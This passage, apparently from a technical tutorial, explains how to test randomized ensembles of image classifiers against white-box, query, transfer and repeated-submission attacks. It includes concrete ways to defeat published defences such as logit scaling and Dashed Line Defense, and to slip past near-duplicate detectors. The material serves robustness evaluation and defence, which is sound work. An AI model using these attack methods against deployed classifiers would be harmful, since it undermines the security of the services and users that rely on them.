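The choice of attack changed the result greatly. Under FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest damaging change, a vote of three differently trained networks kept 77% accuracy when the attack used the summed scores, but only 60% when it went for the weakest member. The table gives the vote's accuracy under other attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03 in the max norm, for three networks trained by one method and three trained by different methods:

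| Attack | Same training method | Different training methods |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the summed scores | 58.9% | 65.2% |
| Summed objectives, every pair of members | 58.3% | 60.6% |
| AutoAttack on the weakest member | 54.9% | 57.3% |
| Best single member | 54.1% | 54.9% |

If the only test were an attack on the summed scores, voting over the three different networks would appear to gain 10 points over the best member. Under the stronger attack, the gain is 2.5 points. The weaker attack overestimates the gain more for the more varied ensemble, so it also exaggerates the value of variety. The strongest attack varied with the ensemble and the basic attack method. For example, with plain PGD, attacking the summed scores worked better than attacking the weakest member when the ensemble was three networks trained by a method called MART.

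An attacker also needs a different target for a vote than for a random draw. Fooling two of five members raises the draw's error by 40 percentage points but leaves a majority vote unchanged. With more than two classes, errors spread across different labels do little harm to a plurality vote, so a thorough attacker tries each wrong label in turn and pushes the members towards it. Trying every minimal majority is practical for small ensembles. Five members have 10 majorities of three, but 21 members have more than 350,000 majorities of eleven.

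A more recent defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, combines predictions from several layers of a network, run on noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues re-evaluated it in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) and found that both its randomness and its combining rule hid useful gradients. Using standard adaptive attacks, they cut its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 to below 15% on both.

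### Warning signs of a bad test

- The reported accuracy exceeds a limit that follows from attacks on the separate members, as it did for boosted adversarial training.
- Restarts or extra steps raise the measured accuracy. The attack is then probably maximizing something other than the error.
- Accuracy falls as the number of draws per gradient rises, and the test stops before it levels off.
- The only evidence of strength is that more steps make no difference. On one DVERGE mixture with adversarial training, PGD on the average loss levelled off at 41.9%, while a stronger version of the lattice climber reached 36.5%.
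- Two reasonable attacks give very different results, as PGD and ARC did on DVERGE. The lower figure may still be too high.
- An attack that sees only answers does better than one that knows the members. Devvrit and colleagues ran such a check on their vote of differently trained networks. The attack without gradients left 62.6% accuracy and the best white-box attack left 57.3%, so this check found no problem.
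- Accuracy stays well above chance at a budget large enough to turn every image plain grey.

### What to report

Another tester should be able to repeat the attack and see how much it might have missed. A report needs at least these entries:

| Entry | What to state |
|---|---|
| Rule | Members, weights, threshold and treatment of ties; fresh randomness or a fixed seed |
| Attacker | Norm, budget, and whether the attacker knows the weights |
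| Data | Number of test inputs, and whether they played any part in choosing members or weights |
| Accuracy without attack | The rule, each member and the alternative voting rule |
| Attacks | PGD on averaged losses and averaged scores, ARC and the lattice climber for a draw; weakest-member and majority-subset attacks for a vote |
| Effort | Steps, step sizes, restarts, member orders, draws per gradient and total gradient computations |
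| Scoring | Exact weights or number of fresh draws; the worst result for each input over all attacks, as well as each attack's average |
| Baselines | The best single member and a fixed vote of the same members, under equally strong attacks |
| Limits | Average weight fooled separately and average weight fooled by one change |
| Search | Subsets tried, and any inputs with a formal proof or certificate |

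Counting gradient computations matters because attacks with the same number of steps can require different amounts of computation. With five members and *T* steps, PGD on the average loss needs 5*T* gradient computations, the lattice climber up to 15*T* and ARC up to 20*T*.

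## Testing against an attacker who can only send queries

Query attacks are common. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang and Chen, 2018) mentions malware writers who upload their programs to VirusTotal, a public scanning site, and keep editing them until the scanners no longer detect them. Random answers make this search harder because the attacker has to estimate from noisy answers what a white-box attacker can compute exactly. With enough queries the noise averages out, so a test has to measure how many queries that takes.

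### Attacks that use returned scores

Many services return a score for every label. In a score-based attack, the attacker tries to lower the *margin*, which is the correct label's score minus the highest other score. The attack succeeds once the margin falls below zero.

Some of these attacks estimate a slope. The attacker picks a random direction *u*, moves the image a small distance μ along it, and compares the two margins *m*:

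$$g=\frac{m(x+\mu u)-m(x)}{\mu}\,u.$$

Averaging *g* over many directions gives an estimate of the gradient, which the attacker can use in PGD. Random search needs no gradient because it tries a random change and keeps it if the margin falls. Square Attack, a random search that alters square patches of pixels, is one of the strongest attacks of this kind. In *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026), it succeeded on every image against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, after 115 queries on average.

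Both methods rely on small differences between answers, which random errors can easily hide. Suppose a change lowers the true margin by 0.02 and each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A random search then detects the improvement only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Averaging ten answers at each point raises this to 81%, and averaging fifty raises it to 98%. Dividing by μ in a slope estimate also magnifies the error, so very small steps are useless against a noisy classifier.

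With a random draw, the two scores may come from different members, whose scores can differ by far more than 0.02. An attacker can average over many draws to recover the ensemble's average score. Like PGD on averaged scores, the resulting attack can miss changes that fool only some of the members.

### Attacks that use labels alone

A label gives no sign of progress until it changes, so label-only attacks search along the boundary between labels. HopSkipJump, the attack that Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, take as their starting point, begins with any image that already gets a wrong label and moves it closer to the original:

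1. Find a point on the boundary by binary search along the straight line between the two images.
2. Send many slightly altered copies of that point. Add up the alterations that give a wrong label and subtract those that give the right one. The sum points roughly towards the wrong side of the boundary.
3. Take a step in that direction and go back to step 1.

Binary search is very sensitive to noise, because one wrong answer sends it permanently into the wrong half of the line. On a small image of a digit, the search takes about 14 halvings, so if each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 51% chance that at least one is. Step 2 is less sensitive to noise. If a share ν of the answers is flipped, it needs 1/(1 − 2ν)² times as many queries for the same accuracy, which is 1.2 times as many at 5% and 25 times as many at 40%.

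An attacker who repeats queries can also learn more from a random draw than from a fixed vote. If a change to an image fools two of five members that had all answered "panda", the fixed vote still returns "panda", and the attacker cannot tell that the change had any effect. Under a random draw, the share of "panda" answers falls from 100% to 60%, which the attacker can detect by repeating the query. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that an attacker can estimate the label probabilities at any input this way, as precisely as they like.

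### What averaging costs

Suppose the right label has a probability of one half plus or minus *m*. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of *n* repeated answers falls on the wrong side with probability at most exp(−2*nm*²). Keeping that below 5% takes

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 20}{2m^2}$$

repeats. For a binary search, the attacker needs all 14 decisions to be right, so each one needs a lower error rate.

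| Distance from one half | Repeats for one decision, 5% error | Repeats per decision for 14 decisions, 5% error overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 38 | 71 |
| 0.1 | 150 | 282 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 1,127 |
| 0.01 | about 15,000 | about 28,000 |

These numbers are cautious, because Hoeffding's inequality overstates the chance of error.

For a small ensemble, the number of repeated queries needed to find the majority vote is limited. With five equally weighted members, the probability of the right label is a multiple of 0.2, so it differs from one half by at least 0.1, and 150 repeats are always enough. With 101 members, the probability can be within 0.005 of one half, and finding the majority vote can take about 61,000 repeats.

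### Attackers who allowed for randomness

An attacker may not need anything as precise as the majority vote. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) tested an ensemble of 50 linear classifiers, each trained on half of the features. The ensemble answered "legitimate" with a probability equal to the share of members voting for that label, which is the same as using the vote of one member drawn at random. The five data sets included phishing pages and mouse movements of people and bots. The attacker sent probes, kept those the ensemble accepted, and built new attack inputs from them.

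Randomness lowered the success rate of a naive attacker by 22.9% on average. A second attacker sent every probe five times and kept only those that the ensemble labeled "legitimate" all five times. An input with a 50% chance of acceptance passes this filter 3% of the time, and one with a 95% chance passes 77% of the time. The filter raised the success rate by 16.7%, to within 5.1% of the rate against a fixed vote of the same ensemble.

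Randomness had some effect, since the second attacker used five times as many queries in the probing phase. But the fixed vote was a weak baseline, since between 93% and nearly 100% of attack inputs evaded it. The attacker could also submit any input, with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

PopSkipJump is an adaptive version of HopSkipJump. It assumes that the probability of the right label follows an S-shaped curve along the search line, and estimates the curve's position, steepness and noise level. Each query goes to the point where the answer should be most informative. The search stops when ten more queries would save no more than about ten in the next step. The estimated noise then determines how many altered copies that step needs, so the attack uses more queries where answers are noisier.

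On MNIST, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues first replaced some of the classifier's output labels at random. With 5% of labels replaced, HopSkipJump's typical adversarial image was almost four times as far from the original as without noise. Repeating each query three times and taking the majority label brought the distance almost back to its noise-free level, but PopSkipJump did slightly better with fewer than half as many queries. With 10% replaced, three repeats were no longer enough, while PopSkipJump was unaffected.

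They then attacked networks that randomly switched off units (dropout), added noise to the input, or cropped and resized it. On 500 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, PopSkipJump found adversarial images about as close to the originals as those HopSkipJump found on the same networks without randomness. They concluded that these defences add almost no robustness against label-only attacks. But at high noise levels, an attack could take a million queries.

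The experiment measured the distance to the point where the right label and a wrong one are equally likely, which is where a vote over many draws would change its answer. It shows that randomness does not hide this boundary from an attacker with enough queries. It did not measure the adversarial risk of a random draw, and the defences it tested randomized a single network instead of drawing from members trained to fail on different changes to the input.

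### Small noise and randomized features

Random Noise Defense (2021) adds a little noise to the input, Boundary Defense (2022) to the output scores, and Randomized Feature Defense (2024) to values inside the network. Dashtbani and colleagues compared these three defences with their own method, random logit scaling, which multiplies all the raw scores by one random factor and so never changes the predicted label.

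The table shows how often Square Attack succeeded against a CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 0.05 in the max norm. The averaging attacker replaced each answer with the mean of ten answers.

| Defence | Accuracy lost without attack | Plain attack, 1,000 queries | Averaging attack, 10,000 queries | Plain attack, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 0.8 points | 56.8% | 82.7% | 89.8% |
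| Input noise, 0.02 | 3.4 points | 57.0% | 74.2% | 79.0% |
| Output noise | 0.4 points | 56.5% | 69.9% | 66.2% |
| Randomized features | 0.6 points | 58.9% | 71.6% | 70.9% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | none | 40.5% | 55.5% | 59.9% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | none | 36.3% | 42.5% | 43.1% |

The averaging attack did much better than the plain attack mostly because it used ten times as many queries. With the same 10,000 queries, the plain attack did about as well. (The last column comes from a separate sample of 1,000 images, so small differences mean little.) A test that varies the number of repeats can show whether averaging helps only if it keeps the total number of queries fixed.

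These defences did make standard attacks harder. Successful runs of Square Attack took an average of 310 queries with the weaker input noise and 668 with randomized features, compared with 115 with no defence. But these averages exclude failed runs. The average against the widest logit scaling was 92 queries, lower than with no defence, because the attack succeeded quickly on the easy images and never on the rest.

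Against logit scaling, an attacker also has a better option than averaging, which is to minimize a ratio that the random factor doesn't change. Suppose the raw scores for three labels are 4, 2 and 1, and the random factor is 3, so the attacker sees 12, 6 and 3. The top label's lead over the second, divided by its lead over the third, is 2/3 in both cases because the factor cancels. This ratio reaches zero exactly when the margin does, so the attacker can minimize it instead of the margin and face no randomness. The attack requires raw scores for at least three labels, which the service returns in the setting that Dashtbani and colleagues assume.

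### Two defences from 2026

The newest defences against score-based attacks mostly distort the scores in a fixed way rather than at random. An earlier defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), makes the returned margin rise and fall in waves as the true margin falls, so a search gets stuck in a trough. Dashtbani and colleagues beat AAA by reversing the search direction whenever the search stalled, which raised the success rate of Square Attack from 45.8% to 81.4%.

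#### Dashed Line Defense

Fu, Guo and Luo try to block this reversal in *Dashed Line Defense* (February 2026). Their defence divides the range of margins into intervals of length 6. If the true margin is *r* above the bottom of its interval, the defence returns a margin either 1.8 + 0.7*r* or 1.8 − 0.3*r* above the bottom. As the true margin falls, the first value falls and the second rises. The defence switches between them in narrow bands of *r*, so an attacker can't rely on either lowering or raising the returned margin.

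Fu and colleagues also describe and reject a version that picks between the two values by a coin toss. An attacker can repeat a query until both values appear, keep the larger one, which always follows the true margin, and then run an ordinary attack. They put the expected number of queries per input at five, but for two equally likely values it is only three.

Their main experiment would not have exposed this weakness, because the attackers adapted to score distortion in general but never repeated a query. They ran Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with 2,500 queries each and four tactics: the standard one, reversal, and two that sometimes accept a worse image. In the worst case for each version, a WideResNet-50 network kept 61.3% accuracy with the random version and 60.9% with the fixed one.

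The 60.9% is weak evidence for the fixed version too. It comes from simulated annealing, which left even the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy, while the standard attack left it with 1.6%. An attacker who knows the constants can also undo the distortion from a single answer. The first formula always returns at least 1.8 above the bottom of the interval and the second at most 1.8, so the attacker can tell which one produced the answer. An answer of 4.6 means *r* = (4.6 − 1.8)/0.7 = 4, and an answer of 0.6 means *r* = (1.8 − 0.6)/0.3 = 4. This also works on the random version, without repeating any queries.

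#### Gradient confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, October 2026) introduces the gradient-confusion defence. For each query, the defence alters the probabilities so that the top label stays the same but the slope an attacker would estimate points away from the true one. Javeri and colleagues correctly argue that averaging removes random errors but cannot remove a fixed bias.

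With 1,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded on 30.7% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 99.4% without a defence and 47.3% with logit scaling. Against a vision transformer on ImageNet, it succeeded on 33.8%. Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on the transformer. The first, which averaged ten answers, succeeded on 24.0% of images, and the second, reversal, succeeded on 30.1%. They report the higher of these two rates as the worst case.

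Both figures are below the 33.8% of the ordinary attack, so neither attack was adapted to this defence. Averaging ten identical answers wastes nine of them. The measured slopes also suggest that a better attack exists. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the exposed direction was on average 25 to 28 degrees from the true one, and a small enough step in any direction less than 90 degrees from the true one still lowers the true margin.

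Results from different papers are hard to combine. For input noise of 0.01, Javeri and colleagues found a success rate of 80.5% with 1,000 queries, while Dashtbani and colleagues found 56.8% with the same attack, data set, network design and perturbation budget. This gap is larger than most of the differences between defences.

### Transfer attacks

An attacker can avoid most of the queries by building a substitute. They send inputs to the service, train their own network on the answers, run a white-box attack on that network, and submit the result. Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, note that this takes at most about ten rounds of queries, and that the attacker can send all the queries in a round at once. By their account, direct label-only attacks of the time needed at least 10,000 queries, each depending on earlier answers.

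Randomizing the ensemble's answers does little to stop an attacker who can only send queries. A network trained on many randomly drawn labels learns roughly how likely each label is, so the attacker doesn't need to repeat any input to average out the randomness.

Shi and colleagues put the randomness into training instead. Each member of their ensemble learns to separate two random groups of classes, for example cats and ships from everything else. Every class has its own pattern of answers across the members, and the ensemble abstains if an input's pattern is not close to that of any class. The operator draws the groups once and keeps them secret. The trained classifier is fixed, so an attacker learns nothing new by repeating a query.

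Their security proof covers an attacker who chooses all the queries in advance. It also assumes, without proof, that no single change to an input fools nearly every member the random grouping could produce. They also tested ten rounds of substitute training, but explicitly excluded attackers who send tens of thousands of queries and adjust each one based on the last answer, as HopSkipJump does.

### A higher price or fewer adversarial examples

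Logit scaling, Dashed Line Defense and gradient confusion never change the predicted label. Any image that fools the undefended network therefore still fools the defended one, and the adversarial risk is the same. These defences can only make adversarial examples harder to find, and only for attackers who rely on scores. HopSkipJump uses only labels, so the defences do not affect it.

Drawing a member at random for each query can lower the adversarial risk if the ensemble has a large enough matching-penny gap, and the unpredictable answers also slow the attacker's search. Suppose the best member keeps 45% accuracy under the strongest white-box attack, while the random draw keeps 47% under that attack and 70% under a query attack. The 70% is 25 points above the best member's 45%. Two of those points come from removing adversarial examples. The other 23 come from the difficulty of finding the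 remaining examples through queries, and will shrink as attackers send more queries or find better methods.

Making an attack take more queries can still be useful, because it gives the operator time to notice. At ten queries a second, an attack with 115 queries takes 12 seconds and one with a million takes 28 hours. The extra time helps much less if the attacker can reuse one adversarial example many times or can make it on a substitute model.

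### A test protocol

1. Compare the random rule with a fixed vote of the same members, using the same images, perturbation budget and voting threshold. In a spam example by Yang and Chen, a spammer must change two features to get past a majority of three decision trees, but three features if the filter draws two trees and both must answer "not spam". The extra change comes from requiring agreement, and a fixed rule that required the same two trees to agree would gain just as much.
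2. Give every attacker the same total number of queries, and count repeats. Plot the share of successful attacks against the number of queries, up to at least 10,000 for scores and far more for labels. A curve that is still rising at the end shows a delay, not a limit.
3. Decide in advance what counts as success. Against a random rule, score the final image as in a white-box test. Otherwise one lucky wrong answer during the search counts as an adversarial example.
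4. Run a score-based attack that averages 1, 5, 10 and 50 answers within the same total, and keep the best result. If the defence distorts scores by a known formula, try to invert the formula first.
5. Run a label-only attack that adapts to noise, such as PopSkipJump, even if the service returns scores. An attacker can always ignore them.
6. Train a second ensemble by the same recipe, attack it with the white-box methods for mixtures, and send the resulting images to the target. Also train a substitute on the target's own answers.
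7. Report the white-box result next to the query results. If transferred images succeed where direct queries fail, the failure came from the attacker's search, and the adversarial examples are still there.

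## Testing against repeated submission of the same input

An attacker can defeat any rule that is sometimes wrong on a given input by resubmitting that input until the rule errs, without the search that a query attack needs. Lucas and colleagues call this weakness the "nag factor", after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in.

### How long an input survives

Suppose a rule labels an input correctly with probability *p* and makes a new, independent draw for every query. Two answers in a row are both right with probability *p* × *p*, and *N* answers are all right with probability

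$$p^{N}.$$

If each independent random draw classifies the input correctly with probability *p*, an attacker who submits it *N* times gets at least one wrong answer with probability 1 − *p*ᴺ. When *p* is 0.9, the attacker's chance of success passes one half at the seventh try and reaches about 90% by the 22nd.

A random committee lasts much longer. With two classes and the same *p*, a committee of 11 errs about 3 times in 10,000. Over 1,000 tries, the chance of at least one error is about 26%. The attacker has an even chance of success after about 2,300 tries, or four minutes at ten queries a second.

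Committees err much more often when the members are more evenly split. If the attacker can alter the image so that *p* falls to 0.6, a committee of 11 errs on a quarter of the tries. Even a committee of 101 errs on about 2% of them, which gives the attacker an even chance of at least one error in about 35 tries. To keep the chance of any error in *N* tries below 1%, the error rate per try has to be below about 0.01/*N*, or 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 tries.

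When the ensemble makes a fresh random draw for each submission, the attacker gains nothing by altering the image differently each time. The chance that the ensemble classifies every altered copy correctly is the product of the copies' values of *p*, which is lowest when every copy is the one with the lowest *p*. The best image to resubmit is therefore the most damaging one from a white-box test.

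### Fresh draws, a fixed seed and a fixed vote

Take ten equally weighted members and two classes. On 80% of the inputs, nine members are right, and on the other 20%, four are right. The table gives the share of inputs on which every answer is right when the attacker repeats each input:

| Rule | 1 try | 2 tries | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, fresh randomness | 80% | 68% | 28% | about 0% | 0% |
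| Random committee of 11, fresh randomness | 85% | 81% | 80% | 78% | 60% |
| Random draw, one fixed seed (average over seeds) | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Fixed vote of all ten | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The draw, the fixed seed and the vote are equally accurate on a single try, so a test that queries each input once would miss the difference. (The committee may draw a member more than once. It starts ahead because it is sometimes right where the majority is wrong.)

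In comparing fresh and fixed randomness, Lucas and colleagues state as a guarantee for each input that *p*ᴺ is at most *q*, the accuracy of the fixed version. This is true on average over seeds, because the average of *q* is *p* and *p*ᴺ is never larger than *p*, but it can fail for a particular input and seed. If *p* is 0.9, one seed in ten picks a member that is wrong on that input, so *q* is 0 and fresh draws do better.

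A fixed rule that is wrong on an input stays wrong, so an attacker who finds such an error can reuse it without limit. In 1,000 submissions of an input with *p* = 0.9, a fresh draw each time gives about 100 errors. A fixed seed gives none with probability 0.9 and 1,000 with probability 0.1, so the expected number is also 100. Fixing the seed therefore concentrates errors on fewer inputs without changing their expected number.

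A fixed seed also protects only against exact repetition. In the earlier example with two linear members, one change to the input at (0, −2) fools *f*₁ and a different change fools *f*₂. If the operator has secretly settled on one of them, the attacker can try both changes and is certain to succeed by the second try. These are the adversarial risks over all four inputs in that example, when the attacker may choose each change freely:

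| Rule | 1 try | 2 tries | Unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal draw, fresh randomness | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| One member, drawn once and kept secret | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fixed vote, "both say yes" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a fixed seed, a persistent attacker removes the benefit of the matching-penny gap and raises the risk to the members' average. Drawing a new member for each submission is even less robust. With unlimited tries, the attacker succeeds on every input where any member can be fooled, so the ensemble is at most as robust as its worst member. Here, two tries already make it less robust than either member alone.

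### What happened when researchers fixed the seed

Lucas and colleagues measured survival for randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, randomly divided the resulting labels into groups of *n*, and took the most common label in each group as one prediction. They used the share of wrong predictions as the image's error rate and calculated from it the image's chance of surviving any number of tries. For comparison, they used one fixed set of noise samples for every prediction.

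The fresh version fell below the fixed one at every group size tested, including the usual 100 copies per prediction. The attacker did not have to alter the images. With groups of 100, however, each image has only 1,000 predictions. Even if all of them are right, the true error rate could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, so the experiment provides little evidence about how such images would fare over tens of thousands of tries.

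Their next experiment tested whether fresh randomness helps against a white-box attack. They made fixed-seed versions of three defences and ran PGD on both versions of each:

- Randomized smoothing was about equally robust with fresh and fixed noise once it used five or more copies. This is some evidence that the benefit comes from averaging, even though smoothing's certificate does not cover noise that the attacker knows.
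- A defence built on an energy-based model adds noise to the image, then adjusts the image step by step towards what the model scores as more likely. The two versions were nearly identical at all four perturbation sizes.
- DiffPure adds noise to the image and uses a diffusion model to remove it, ideally along with the attacker's changes. Its robust accuracy was 67% with one fixed seed, 83% when it alternated between two seeds, and 88% with fresh noise. Three seeds in rotation did as well as fresh noise.

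Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising, since the fixed version kept 76% of it. But 21 points is a large loss, and adding a second seed removes most of it. An attacker can easily average over two known noise patterns, so this jump in accuracy suggests that the attack failed because the answer changed between steps. The 88% accuracy under attack is also close to DiffPure's accuracy on unaltered images in other tests, so the attack had hardly any effect.

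### Later tests of DiffPure

Stronger attacks greatly lowered the estimates. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) finds that PGD with gradients averaged over random draws is stronger against such defences than AutoAttack, from which Lucas and colleagues took their version of PGD. *ADBM* (2024) attributes other high estimates to attacks with too few steps or too few draws per gradient.

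Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *DiffHammer*, wrote an attack that looks for noise patterns with a shared weakness and ignores the rest. They scored it both per try and over ten tries. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, corrected errors in the gradient code of earlier tests and also tried a majority vote over ten purified copies. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, gave the attacker the exact noise that the defence would use. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the max norm, though the networks behind the defence differ:

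| Test of DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 70.6% |
| *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | 46.8% |
| *ADBM* | 45.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, average per try | 42.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, all of ten tries right | 22.7% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority of ten copies | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues, no copy wrong | 17.2% |
| Liu and Wei, noise known to the attacker | 23.7% |

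The last result is hard to reconcile with the 67% that Lucas and colleagues found for a fixed seed. The most likely explanation is that the earlier test used a weak attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also finds that the defence loses most of its robustness when the attacker knows every random value.

Liu and Wei go too far in attributing the whole difference between known and unknown noise to misleading gradients. Changes they made for one noise pattern left 77.4% accuracy when tested on another, so different patterns often fail on different changes. Part of the difference may therefore be a real matching-penny gap, but nobody has measured how large that part is.

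Resubmission removes this advantage too. Wang and colleagues found that 46.3% of the images under attack were classified correctly on some tries and incorrectly on others, so accuracy on a single try is a poor guide to accuracy over ten. Even without an attack, accuracy fell from 91.0% per try to 76.6% over ten. They also put DiffPure, a random defence, in front of a fixed, adversarially trained network that had a robust accuracy of 60.0% by itself. With DiffPure added, robust accuracy was at most 51.8% per try and 35.2% over ten tries.

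The 17.2% from Kassis and colleagues gives the attacker up to 1,000 chances, because they checked ten copies at each of up to 100 steps of the attack and stopped at the first error. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) recommends saving the final altered images and scoring them on new draws. It did this with images from an earlier attack and found substantially higher accuracy than the original test had reported. For an energy-based defence, scoring saved images took 27 seconds per image instead of 13 minutes.

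### Searching small subspaces

A fixed rule also allows a simple check on whether a gradient attack has failed. Lucas and colleagues pick one to six directions in the space of images and classify a grid of points along them, within the perturbation budget. They then run PGD restricted to the same directions. If the grid contains adversarial examples but PGD misses them, the gradients are probably misleading.

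They tried this on an undefended network and on *k*-Winners-Take-All, a fixed defence that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and that other researchers had already broken. The Euclidean budget was 0.5. The table gives the share of vulnerable images that each method found, counting an image as vulnerable if any method fooled the network on it:

| Network | Grid | Random points | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 20 starts |
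|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| *k*-Winners-Take-All | 95% | 88% | 63% | 86% | 91% |

On the defended network, PGD with one start missed more than a third of the vulnerable images. In six dimensions, it still missed 17% with 20 starts, while the grid missed none.

This check takes far more queries when the answers are random. Nine positions along each of six directions give up to 531,441 points per image, and a random rule would need many queries at each point. The check can expose a bad attack, but finding no adversarial examples on the grid is only weak evidence of robustness, because six directions are a tiny part of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image.

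### Average accuracy or worst of *N*

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues reply to Lucas and colleagues that they themselves measure expected accuracy, the classifier's long-run average. This is the right measure when every error does the same harm and the harms add up. For example, an advertiser might lose a cent each time a classifier puts an advert on the wrong page. If the classifier is right about a page with probability *p*, 1,000 repeats of that page cost 1,000(1 − *p*) cents on average. An error after a run of right answers on one page costs the same as an error on any other page.

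Worst-of-*N* accuracy is the right measure when one success gives the attacker most of what they want. A single accepted face can open an account, and a single undetected program can infect a network. *N* should be the number of tries the system allows. Wang and colleagues use ten, with logins in mind. Kassis and colleagues object that attackers can retry without limit against spam or phishing filters that keep no record of earlier attempts.

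Worst-of-*N* accuracy is the average of *p*ᴺ over the inputs, where *p* is the probability that an input is classified correctly on one try. This can be very different from the average accuracy raised to the power *N*. DiffPure's accuracy of 42.5% per try would fall to 0.02% over ten tries if every image had the same *p*, but the measured figure was 22.7%. Some images are classified correctly almost every time and others almost never, so repetition only affects those in between.

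### When another try pays

Suppose each success is worth *G* to the attacker and each failure costs *L*. One more try gains (1 − *p*)*G* and loses *pL* on average, so it pays only if

$$p<\frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If an attacker gains 100 times as much from a success as they lose from a failure, the threshold is 0.990, so a draw that is right 90% of the time is well worth attacking. The attacker fails nine times on average before succeeding, so the attack is worthwhile whenever *G* is more than nine times *L*. Against the committee that errs 3 times in 10,000, *G* has to be about 3,400 times *L*.

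When an attacker loses nothing by failing, as is nearly true of bulk spam, any input with *p* below 1 is worth attacking. Slightly reducing the error rate then delays the attacker but does not deter them. Raising *L* can work better. For example, if each failure leads to a ban and the attacker loses nine times what they would gain from a success, attacking is worthwhile only where *p* is below 0.1.

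Unlike random voting, a fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same input, so an input that fools the ensemble once will fool it every time. Resubmitting an input that failed will never work, so it makes sense for the attacker to try a different one after each failure.

### Remedies

#### Rate limits

A limit of *M* tries per account caps the success rate at 1 − *p*ᴹ for each account. With *p* = 0.9 and three tries, the cap is 27%, but an attacker with ten accounts gets 30 tries and succeeds 96% of the time. Accounts can be cheap, and Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, cite a campaign to copy Anthropic's Claude model that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

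The same calculation applies to private databases. *bioETH-Beacon* (2026) describes a genetic database that adds a random whole number from 0 to *B* − 1 to each count before releasing it. Someone who repeats a query and keeps the lowest answer learns the true count once the added number is 0. The probability that this happens within *k* queries is 1 − (1 − 1/*B*)ᵏ, which first exceeds one half at the sixth query when *B* = 8. The paper concludes that such noise only makes probing harder, and recommends combining it with measures such as limits for each user or stored answers to repeated queries.

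#### Detecting near-duplicates

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of each account's queries and comparing each new query with its nearest neighbours in that history to find suspiciously similar ones. *Blacklight* (2020) instead stores short fingerprints of all queries in one shared table, so switching accounts does not help the attacker. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) notes that such detectors have cut the success rate of leading query attacks to as low as 0%.

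Exact repeats are the easiest to detect, so a persistent attacker will vary the input. Two altered copies of one image differ by at most twice the perturbation budget, so a detector that flagged every pair within that distance would catch them all. Real detectors compare compressed features or fingerprints instead, and can miss some of these pairs. According to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), attackers can adjust the direction and size of their changes to stay below the similarity threshold.

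A looser threshold flags more attackers but also more honest users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are naturally almost identical. After a match, the operator can usually return the earlier answer without hurting honest users, but rejecting the query or banning the account can hurt them.

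#### Remembering the first answer

If the operator stores the first answer to each input and returns it from then on, the input survives N submissions with probability *p* instead of *p*ᴺ. All servers have to share this record and keep it long term, because if it expires after a day, an attacker can get one new draw a day.

If a record of past inputs requires an exact match, an input with one pixel changed by one step will not match the original. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) warns that adding the same noise whenever a query is repeated only marginally impedes attackers who average answers, because they can get the same information with different queries.

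#### A secret seed computed from the input

An operator can get the same consistency without storing anything. *PriPeARL* (2018) describes how LinkedIn adds noise to its advertising statistics. One option is to compute a cryptographic hash of the query and a secret key, and use it as the seed for the noise. A repeated query then gets the same noise. In an ensemble, the operator would use the hash to choose which member classifies the input.

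The key has to stay secret because an attacker who could compute the hash would know which member classifies each version of an image, and could look for a version that goes to a member they can fool. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) finds that machine-learning software often sets seeds insecurely, for example from a fixed string or the system time.

Even with a secret key, a tiny change to the input triggers a new draw of the member. A CIFAR image has more than 3,000 versions that differ from it by one brightness step in one value. Such a step changes hardly any member's label, but each version has a new hash, so *N* versions give the attacker *N* nearly independent draws with about the same *p*. The survival probability is again *p*ᴺ, and a version that succeeds once will succeed every time it is resubmitted.

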